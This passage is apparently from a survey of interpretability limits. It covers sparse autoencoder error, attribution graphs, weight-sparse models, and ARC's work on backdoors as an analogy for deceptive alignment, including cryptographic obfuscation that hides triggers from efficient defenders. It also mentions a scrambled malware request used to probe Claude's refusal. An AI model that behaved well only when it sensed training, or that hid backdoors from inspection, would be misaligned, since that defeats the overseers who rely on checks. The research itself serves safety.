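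In the XOR network, the circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no components, yet both match the network on every input. Both are also patching-robust with δ = 0, because the components outside each circuit always cancel when their values come from the same input. Either circuit can be used to bound the network's output.

Which circuit the researcher has found matters if they want to monitor or edit the network. If they found v₂ and v₄, they would have a certificate that all the other components, including v₁, can be replaced together without changing the output. But the certificate doesn't cover replacing only some of them. If v₁ alone is set to zero and every other component keeps running, the remaining terms cancel and the network outputs 0 for every input.

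## How much of a large language model remains unexplained

A network that finds the largest of four numbers can be reduced to five tables, so anyone who explains it can see exactly what the explanation leaves out. Nobody can do this for a language model with billions of weights. Researchers instead measure how much is unexplained, and the explained share ranges from about 25% to 99.96% depending on what they measure.

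### Splitting an activation into features and error

Many of these measurements start with the activations at one layer. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with about 9 billion weights, each token's activation is a list of 3,584 numbers. The model seems to represent far more than 3,584 features there, as overlapping directions in the same space. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It learns a dictionary of thousands or millions of directions and rewrites each activation x as

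x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + e,

where b is a constant, d₁ to dₘ are the directions (the features), and the strengths z₁ to zₘ are nearly all zero. The last term, e, is the reconstruction error. It is like the remainder r, except that it sits in an activation partway through the network and not in the final scores. The usual measure of its size is the unexplained share of variance, which is the average of ‖e‖² divided by the average squared distance of x from its mean.

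Bigger dictionaries leave less unexplained, but with diminishing returns. For one middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives this fitted curve:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317).

The formula gives 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. Getting to 20% would take about 16 million, and no number of features would get below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation from the sizes people have tried, and a different method might do better.

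The curve comes from *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), which studied the error itself, using about 247,000 activations from Gemma and Llama models. A linear function of x could predict about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between autoencoders. It could predict the error's size much better, usually accounting for over 90% of the variation. This was unexpected, because random leftovers would not be so predictable. The autoencoders seem to be missing whole groups of directions.

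The linear formula predicts part of the error but doesn't explain what the missing directions represent. The rest of the error is more concerning because, in the middle layers, it stays about the same size as the dictionary grows, if the number of features active at once is held fixed. Larger autoencoders also do badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

Researchers test whether the error affects the model's predictions by replacing x with the reconstruction and measuring how much the loss (a score for how badly the model predicts the next token) rises. They often report the result as "loss recovered", which depends on the baseline they compare it with. Suppose the loss is normally 3.0 and rises to 3.1 with the reconstruction. If replacing x with zeros gives a loss of 10, the autoencoder has recovered 6.9/7, or 98.6%. If replacing x with its average gives a loss of 5, the same autoencoder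 has recovered only 95%.

Engels and colleagues added the two parts of the error back one at a time. Each reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the part that persists in larger autoencoders also affects the model's predictions.

### A dominant direction that flatters the score

Very large activations can also make the unexplained share misleading. In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first, have activations so large that a single direction accounts for most of the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

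An autoencoder reconstructs that direction almost perfectly. If w is its share of the variance, then

total unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere).

For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, 1 − w, the share of variance outside the single direction, is about 0.11%. The autoencoder left 33% of that share unexplained, but this is only 0.33 × 0.11% ≈ 0.04% of the total variance, so it still scored 99.96%.

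Across the models that Delisle and Tan tested, autoencoders with 64 active features failed to explain 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Handling that direction separately cut this error by up to 34% and the damage from splicing by up to 44%. Among published autoencoders, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction is typically about twice the overall unexplained share for Google's Gemma Scope 2, and about 99 times the overall share for Qwen Scope. The Qwen Scope ratio falls to about 1.03 after removing the 0.8% of activations that are extremely large, as its developers did during training.

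### Error nodes

An autoencoder describes what a layer represents but not how the network computes it. To study the computation, researchers use transcoders, which learn to produce an MLP layer's output from its input using a few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing*. Each feature in these transcoders reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Their replacement model uses these transcoders in place of all the MLP layers and keeps the original attention layers.

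The replacement model makes errors at every layer, and they compound. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer model, using a transcoder with 10 million features, and ran it on varied text. Its predicted next token matched the original model's 50% of the time. This was a fairly hard test, because they kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

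To study a particular prompt, they therefore run the original model, record what the features miss at each layer and token, and add it to the replacement model as an "error node". They also fix the attention at its values from the original run. The replacement model's output then matches the original exactly, but only because the error nodes supply what the features miss.

An attribution graph then shows how much each feature, input token and error node contributes to later features and to the output. Researchers can use it to trace a feature back to whatever activated it, but they can't trace back past an error node, because error nodes have no inputs in the graph.

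Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the input to each node that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight for nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, completeness is 80% and the replacement score is 61%. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If features supply 80% of the input at each step, only 64% of the influence along two-step paths avoids error nodes, and only 33% along five-step paths.

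More recent work reports higher scores on smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reaches about 95% completeness and a replacement score of about 80% on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found that both scores rise as a conversation gets longer, for reasons that are still unclear.

High scores also don't measure how well the graph explains attention, because the graph treats attention as fixed. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed the model copying the letter B from the correct option. It did not show how the model chose 1945, because that happened in the attention layers.

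*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported that attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even for those prompts, the graphs showed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate of a quarter is a rough judgement from March 2025 about a model released in October 2024, which much larger models have since replaced.

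| Measure | Model | Explained share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variance at one layer | Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | Delisle and Tan, 2026 |
| Variance outside the dominant direction | Qwen-2.5-7B | 67% | Delisle and Tan, 2026 |
| Reconstruction of MLP outputs | 18-layer model | 88.5% | Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 |
| Reconstruction of MLP outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.3% | Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 |
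| Influence that avoids error nodes | GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B | about 80% | *CLT-Forge*, 2026 |
| Influence that avoids error nodes (one graph) | 18-layer model | 61% | Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 |
| Next tokens matched by features and attention alone | 18-layer model | 50% | Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 |
| Prompts with a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 25% | Lindsey and colleagues, 2025 |

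These are shares of different things, so they can't be combined into one figure for how much of a model people understand.

### Why a high explained share does not limit behaviour

Even an explanation that truly covered 99% of the variance in a model's activations would not bound what the model does. For example, suppose an activation has two independent parts. The first, u, reflects the topic of a request and is equally likely to be +10 or −10. The second, s, is +1 if the request is malicious and −1 if it isn't, and the two cases are equally likely. The variances of u and s are 100 and 1, so an explanation that covers u and omits s explains 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance.

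Now suppose a later layer decides whether to answer or refuse. The lead of "answer" over "refuse" is 0.2u − 5s.

| u | s | Lead in the full model | Lead according to the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +1 | 2 − 5 = −3 (refuse) | 2 (answer) |
| +10 | −1 | 2 + 5 = 7 (answer) | 2 (answer) |
| −10 | +1 | −2 − 5 = −7 (refuse) | −2 (refuse) |
| −10 | −1 | −2 + 5 = 3 (answer) | −2 (refuse) |

The unexplained 1% of the variance determines the output every time, and the explanation is right half the time. This can happen because the margin condition depends on how much the remainder can change the scores, which variance does not measure.

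Something like this happens in real models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split a language model's representation of a concept into two components. One was built from directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, and typically held only 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped this component for another concept's, that concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the other component, which held over 90% of the variance, did this in only 5% of trials. The experiment used one task on proprietary models, and nobody seems to have replicated it.

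Rare features are an even bigger problem for a guarantee. Variance is an average, so they barely affect it. A feature with a strength of 10 on one token in a million, and zero on the rest, would increase the variance in this example by only about one part in a million, yet on that token it is as large as u.

Autoencoders tend to miss rare features. The survey also describes work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. They trained autoencoders with exactly 3,200 features, enough for one per direction. Two common designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The best design tested recovered 43%.

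Unusual inputs to a language model also produce larger errors. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled capitals and jumbled letters. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal. People write prompts like this to get around a model's safeguards, and a worst-case guarantee would have to cover such prompts.

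Later layers can also magnify a small error. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to the original model and to the version with error nodes, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical), but the differences grew much larger over further layers. The error nodes make the two models match on the unchanged prompt, but don't ensure that they still match after a change.

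### The hope of listing every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 Anthropic study of small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, suggested a way to make claims about a model's behaviour on every input without checking each one. The researchers hoped that interpretability could eventually list all of a model's features. If everything the model computes is built from features, one could then show that it does not deceive people by checking that it has no features or circuits for doing so.

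Sparse autoencoders produce only an incomplete version of such a list. This is clearest in networks trained on chess games, where researchers know what there is to find. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Karvonen and colleagues (2024) tested how well individual features could identify facts about the board, such as which piece is on a square. The best autoencoders scored 0.48 out of 1, while simple classifiers trained to look for each fact scored 0.98, so the autoencoders had missed much of the information in the network. The classifiers can't replace the list, because they find only what someone thought to look for.

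The lists also change from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose, who trained autoencoders on the same data from Llama-3-8B and found that only about 30% of features appeared in both runs. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that seemed most important in one run had no match in another. Much of this instability among the top features arises because each autoencoder builds the dominant direction out of different pieces. When that direction is handled separately, most of the top 50 features recur, but only about half to two-thirds of features across the whole dictionary do.

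*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that sparse autoencoder features are not a unique way to divide up a model's activity. It notes that the spaces spanned by groups of features are more reproducible than the features themselves. That is encouraging for science, but it is much harder to search a list of spaces for something like deception than to search a list of features.

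Even a stable list of features would need accurate labels. Ameisen and colleagues chose twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split that role among many narrower features, and larger transcoders split features further. Sometimes a specific feature takes over some of the cases a general one would cover, so the general feature comes to represent something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". If a feature labelled "deception" has similar exceptions, someone checking it could find it inactive even when the model is being deceptive.

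A behaviour can also result from a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer a question. If they do so when they shouldn't, the model makes something up. Attribution graphs normally show only active features, so they normally leave out the suppressed features whose inactivity causes this mistake.

Some researchers now try to list components of the weights instead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a method by Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) that splits a network's weight matrices into simple pieces and marks which ones matter for each input. It must be possible to remove the others in any combination, including the most harmful one, without changing the output much, much as in a pessimal ablation. On a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, the method found 6,500 to 7,000 active pieces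 whether the researchers allowed it half the usual number of pieces or four times as many. This count was far more stable than that of the transcoders in the same comparison, which found more features whenever they were allowed more. But the method did not fully meet its own requirement, because a 320-step search found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically.

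### Removing the unexplained part

If nobody can explain the remainder, one could remove it and use only the explained part. A proof would then need to cover only the explained part, but that part would have to be good enough to use on its own.

The 18-layer replacement model shows the drawbacks of doing this after training. Its predictions differ from the original model's on half of the harder tokens, and it still contains all the original attention layers, which the features don't explain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a similar problem with circuits that Marks and colleagues built from autoencoder features in a small language model. Removing the error nodes from the network's main pathway severely disrupted the model.

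The alternative is to train a network that leaves less to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set most of a transformer's weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

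They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every node outside it was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

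This kind of network could make proofs easier. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A proof that no hidden signal cancels the circuit would have to account for the other 32, whereas a single neuron in an ordinary network can have thousands of connections. Gao and colleagues tested the circuits by ablation on examples of each task instead of attempting a proof, and they acknowledge that this is an imperfect measure of whether a circuit is faithful.

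The researchers did predict a failure from their understanding of one model. That model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the full model did then close nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A guarantee requires this kind of knowledge because it concerns inputs outside the original task examples.

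Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the best systems. At that rate, a model that costs $10 million to train would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On more complex tasks, some neurons in the circuits still had several functions. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

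Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to produce the other type. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. But each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, with its own reconstruction error. Without a bound on that error, a guarantee about the sparse model would not carry over to the ordinary one.

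### Partial or complete understanding

Researchers disagree about what to do next. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 for "pragmatic" interpretability, which *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes as tying research to safety tasks with measurable results. On this view, interpretability can be useful without explaining a whole model, as one imperfect check alongside others such as behavioural tests and monitoring.

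There is good evidence that many practical tasks do not require a complete explanation of the model, and that the tools developed for explanation are not always the best ones for these tasks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who trained classifiers to detect properties of text from a model's activations. Whether the training data was scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test set, classifiers that used autoencoder features did worse on average than plain logistic regression on the activations.

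Leo Gao, lead author on the weight-sparse models work, argued the opposite in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao still wants to understand networks fully, partly because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on, and thinks that reports of this goal's death "have been greatly exaggerated". For example, someone who tested the model only on short lists would have had no reason to expect its failure on long ones.

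Barez and colleagues treat the two approaches as separate research orientations, and they aim at different kinds of assurance. The pragmatic approach can reduce risk without proving anything, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the checks fail on the same cases. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an interpretability check misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 3% of dangerous models get past both. If the interpretability check misses every model that the tests miss, 10% still get through. There is some reason to worry that the misses overlap, because tests cover unusual inputs least and error nodes can dominate the explanations of those inputs, as with the jumbled malware request.

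A complete explanation would avoid that problem, but it may be unattainable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description". As a compromise for the most advanced models, they suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal, and trying to understand only that model.

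## When the unexplained part may have been selected to hide something

Training selects a large model's weights, and a person may also have tampered with them, so they are not a random draw. This is a problem for the shortcut of assuming that the part of the model that nobody can explain or remove behaves like random noise.

Selection can make errors add up when chance would make them mostly cancel. In the earlier example of 10,000 leftover contributions, each +0.001 or −0.001, if a coin flip sets each sign, the total exceeds 0.5 in size less than once in a million tries. Someone who tries ten million random sets of signs should find about six such totals, and can keep one. Flipping signs one at a time, and keeping every flip that raises the total, gets to 10 in at most 10,000 steps, even though each contribution is still only 0.001 in size and looks like noise. Gradient descent, the usual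 way of training a network, is closer to flipping signs one at a time, because it adjusts every weight in the direction that improves the training score.

### Pieces that cannot act together

Michael Winer of ARC, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), describes the aim as breaking a model into pieces that "can't conspire against you". He wants the pieces to be independent of one another as well as simple. A single neuron is too simple to implement deception, but checking neurons one at a time would miss deception because it depends on how they interact.

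Suppose neurons A and B each output 0 or 1 like independent coin flips. Neuron C outputs A ⊕ B if a request is harmless and the opposite if it is malicious. Whatever the request, any one or two of these neurons look like independent coin flips, but a later neuron that reads all three can still compute whether the request is malicious. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 170 billion groups of three to check, and information can be spread over larger groups in the same way.

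Winer judges independence by what a clever observer with limited computing power would conclude, because in most cases nobody can prove independence. This standard is reasonable for accidental patterns, but selection may have produced coordination that such an observer can't see.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

One way to study this mathematically is through backdoors, which are changes to a model that make it behave differently only when the input contains a secret trigger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) uses them as a stand-in for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when it sees signs that it is in training and uncooperatively when those signs are missing. In this analogy, the training process corresponds to the attacker who inserts the backdoor.

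Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is possible to give a model a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights alone can detect. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore give the defender an easier task, which is to judge whether one particular input is the trigger. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1. It must belong to an agreed class, such as all networks of a certain size.
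2. A random draw from the distribution picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's complete description and must say which pair it is.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, even one who knows the strategy.

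The defender has a chance because the attacker must choose f before the trigger is drawn at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick two functions that differ on one input, and the defender could not tell which was the original. Even a random trigger would not help if the attacker saw it before choosing f, because the attacker could then make f the unusual function and f* the ordinary one.

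### Defenders with unlimited computing power

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of weights.

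If ε is about 1/d, the attacker can use d inputs of this kind, choose the original answers at random, and change only the answer for x*. The other answers carry no information about the original answer for x*, so the defender can only guess it.

If ε is much smaller, the defender can work out what the original function would probably have answered. They label a sample of random inputs using the function they received, learn a new function from the sample, and check whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. The sample must be small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ. The defender can make the result more reliable by repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote. For d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each sample can have m = 200,000 inputs, with at most a 20% chance of including a tampered answer. With enough votes, the defender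 wins with probability at least about 1 − 3d/m, or 98.5%.

ARC doubts that this strategy would carry over to deceptive alignment, although it looks promising. If the training set has roughly as many examples as the model has weights, bad behaviour on many more than 1/d of the inputs would show up during training, which would tend to remove it. But learning a new model might reproduce the deception, since ordinary training produced it. The trigger would also not be random, because it would depend on the model's reasoning about whether it is in training. Finally, the exact strategy takes exponential time, although an efficient version exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn.

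### A defence that looks at the mechanism

Decision trees allow a different defence. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, branching left or right after each check, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the checks made on the suspicious input and flag it if there are too many.

A random input reaches a particular leaf 30 checks down with probability 2⁻³⁰. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance of needing 30 or more checks is therefore at most 1,000/2³⁰, about one in a million. The attacker fixed f before x* was drawn at random, so x* almost certainly has a short path in f.

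Suppose x* had a short path in f* too, so that each path had fewer than 30 checks. Every input that matches x* on the bits checked along both paths gets the same outputs as x* from both f and f*, so the two functions would disagree on all of them. These inputs make up more than 2⁻⁶⁰ of the total. If ε is 2⁻⁶⁰ or less, the path in f* must have at least 30 checks, and the defender catches x*.

This takes about as much computation as running the tree once, far less than learning a new one. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it relies on how the function computes its answer. They think this approach is more likely to work against deceptive alignment, since whatever a model uses to detect that it is no longer in training should be active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs.

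They have few examples, though, and one by Thomas Read shows why more are hard to find. Read's logical formula differs on only one input, the trigger, from a formula that just checks whether the last two bits are both 1. In its plain form, it contains a part that is on only when all the bits except possibly the last are 1, which is rare enough for a defender to notice. Read rearranged it so that every gate receives every combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time. No gate does anything unusual on the trigger, and a defender would have to rewrite the formula to see the exception.

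### What obfuscation rules out

For Boolean circuits, which can express essentially anything a neural network can, the result for efficient defenders is negative. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, no efficient procedure can tell their scrambled versions apart, even if one program does the task in a straightforward way and the other in a devious way. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build such a scrambler from well-studied cryptographic assumptions.

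Assuming that this scrambling works and that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, Christiano and colleagues prove that the attacker can change a circuit's answer on one input without an efficient defender noticing. Even when given that input, the defender can detect the change hardly better than chance. They can run the circuit and see its answer, but the scrambling hides whether that answer comes from the circuit's usual method or from an exception to it.

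It follows that no efficient method can read every finished network and correctly sort the safe ones from the unsafe ones. This applies to human experts, interpretability tools and AI systems. A cautious method can still avoid giving false assurances, as compact proofs do, but it can't tell a harmless scrambled circuit from the backdoored version, so it has to reject both. Obfuscation therefore prevents such methods from certifying some safe networks.

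Removing a backdoor without looking for it also has limits. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found ways to do this for some simple classes of function. They wanted removal to take fewer resources than learning a clean function from scratch, but showed that no method can achieve this for every distribution of inputs. In the worst case, querying the model on chosen inputs is hardly more useful than having random examples.

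### Watching the network form

The obfuscation result assumes the defender sees only the finished circuit. The attacker made it with a secret key, and anyone with that key could easily spot the trigger. ARC wants to give the defender something equivalent to the key by following training from the start and recording structure as it forms.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states this as a conjecture about a training procedure T and an explaining procedure E. T turns a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the random choices of training data, into a trained network. E starts from the same seed, runs alongside T and produces notes, which ARC calls advice, on the network's structure. The conjecture is that for every T there is an E that takes at most a fixed multiple of T's time and whose notes allow an estimate of the network's average behaviour at least as accurate as one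 from random sampling. The notes could be as long as the network and just as unreadable to people. If E took as long as T, training would take twice as much computation, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe.

ARC's 2022 post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a reason to think this is feasible. Each training step changes the model only slightly, so a small change to a good explanation should be enough to keep it good, and finding that change should take no longer than finding the step. ARC called this plausible but unproved.

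One complication is that an explanation can be longer than the rules of the system it explains. In the Game of Life, where a grid of cells follows very simple rules, explaining a regularity may require describing "gliders", patterns of cells that move across the grid. But gliders matter only if they often arise by chance, and then a search that takes no more computation than running the grid should also find them.

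Winer hopes the notes will come to include every fact the model learns. If a model's plan to cause harm relied on chemistry that no human knew, an estimate based on the notes would then account for that chemistry. Extracting every such fact from the finished weights would probably be infeasible.

It is easy to keep a complete record of training, because the code, data and seed determine the weights. But the record is another enormous list of numbers. Unlike a cryptographer's record, which contains an explicit key, a record of gradient descent has nothing labelled as the reason for a behaviour.

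### Notes that nobody can verify

Some of the explaining procedure's notes may be impossible to check afterwards. Suppose a training procedure draws random networks until it finds one whose average output is, by chance, far from what its structure would suggest. The explaining procedure has access to the search, so it can record that the unusual average arose by chance, but someone with only the finished weights has no short way to confirm this.

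ARC accepts this because the accuracy guarantee would come from a general result about T and E, averaged over random seeds, so nobody would need to check the notes for a particular network. Requiring verifiable notes would also exclude true ones, like the note about luck. The estimator could compensate for the missing notes by running longer, but ARC's version of this multiplies the running time by the size of the network, which is a factor of at least 175 billion for a model with 175 billion weights.

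The guarantee would then depend on the model's history as well as its weights. A wrong note from training can make a dangerous model look safe, whereas a wrong hint in a compact proof can only weaken the bound. An outside auditor would have to either trust whoever ran the explaining procedure or repeat the training. A developer who built on somebody else's model would have no notes on its earlier training. Even if everyone involved were honest, the way the procedure finds an explanation might systematically skew the estimate. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* calls this "cherry-picking" and lists it as an unsolved problem.

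### Is training as dangerous as a cryptographer?

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as cryptographic obfuscation, but they find it plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Researchers already find most networks largely unreadable.

A newer paper, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), supports the view that training is a weaker adversary. It considers an attacker who can't set the weights directly and can only plant a backdoor through the labels on training examples. If training installs the trigger rule, it has learned that rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can recover the rule by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with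 7–9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both did no better than chance when it was based on a problem that cryptographers believe is hard to learn.

This is less reassuring for deceptive alignment than for poisoned data. The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and nobody has these for a model whose deception has never been observed. The theorem also assumes that the rule enters training only through labels, but a deceptive model would work out for itself when to misbehave.

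The larger gap in ARC's reply is that nobody has shown that the recording step works on a non-trivial trained network. Winer says ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure on simple examples would be a "huge red flag". In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the output weights. ARC believed it could record the necessary notes during training, but had not finished the method for turning them into an estimate.

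For deeper networks, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also from ARC, gives good guarantees only before training starts. It suggests treating a partly trained network's weights as a random part plus a structured part that training selected, but leaves this to future work. Interpretability research offers limited help here. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), it has mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks, and how those mechanisms form is still largely an open question.

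David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that an explaining procedure could keep up with training even in principle. Matolcsi's example is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A procedure that looks for the best explanation might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model relevant to deception. A 2026 reply on the same page, from someone who had returned to ARC, says the plan no longer requires choosing what to explain. A single explanation, roughly as large as the model, would cover all its learned structure, and the estimator would handle the unstructured details by computing for longer. The reply describes this version as bolder and easier to prove wrong.

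Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, puts the odds at "less than 50-50" that finding explanations is not much harder than finding the behaviours themselves. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

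## Replacing proofs with heuristic explanations

ARC hopes to make estimates from notes on a network's training, and these would rest on heuristic explanations rather than proofs. In the earlier example of 10,000 unexplained contributions of +0.001 or −0.001, a proof has to allow for a total of 10. A heuristic explanation starts from the assumption that the signs are unrelated, which makes the best guess for the total 0. If somebody later points out that 3,000 of the contributions are always positive, the best guess rises to 3.

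ARC calls such conclusions "defeasible", meaning open to revision. It hopes to make them reliable by searching thoroughly for structure in the network.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about claims they can't prove. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out the rule behind much of this reasoning. Suppose we have estimates for the probabilities of two events, A and B, but know of no connection between them. We then presume that they are independent and guess

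P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

If we notice a connection later, we revise the guess.

The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number x, about one number in every ln x is prime. If x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, the probability that both are prime is 1/(ln x)². Adding up these probabilities for every x below a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

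But x and x + 2 are not independent, because they are either both odd or both even. If they were independent, both would be odd a quarter of the time. They are actually both odd half the time, so the estimate doubles. Similarly, if they were independent, the probability that neither is a multiple of 3 would be (2/3)² = 4/9. It is actually 1/3, so the estimate falls by a quarter. Each larger prime requires a smaller correction.

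| Connections included | Latest correction | Estimated pairs below a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6,250 |
| Divisibility by 2 | × 2 | 12,490 |
| Also by 3 | × 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Also by 5 | × 15/16 | 8,780 |
| Also by 7 | × 35/36 | 8,540 |
| By every prime | – | 8,250 |

The true count is 8,169. Every correction is valid, yet the one for divisibility by 2 makes the estimate worse, moving it from about 1,900 too low to about 4,300 too high. Christiano and colleagues don't expect any heuristic method to avoid this, because a correct argument may move the estimate in the opposite direction from the arguments not yet included. By contrast, a newly proved bound either improves on the best one so far or changes nothing.

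A heuristic estimate can be wrong by chance or because someone overlooked a connection, and its probabilities account only for chance. For example, if we treat whether each number is prime as an independent random event, we predict with probability 1 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime. In fact, 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

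Other oversights are harder to spot than that one. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the method predicts about three solutions in positive whole numbers up to a million, and infinitely many overall. There are none, because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a complicated formula, and there are no small ones to start from. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either, but the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread, and mathematicians found some in 1988. The smallest is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

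Christiano and colleagues guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the unsolved problems in number theory listed on Wikipedia. This is their judgement of their own arguments, and they warn against taking the number too seriously.

### From arguments to an estimate

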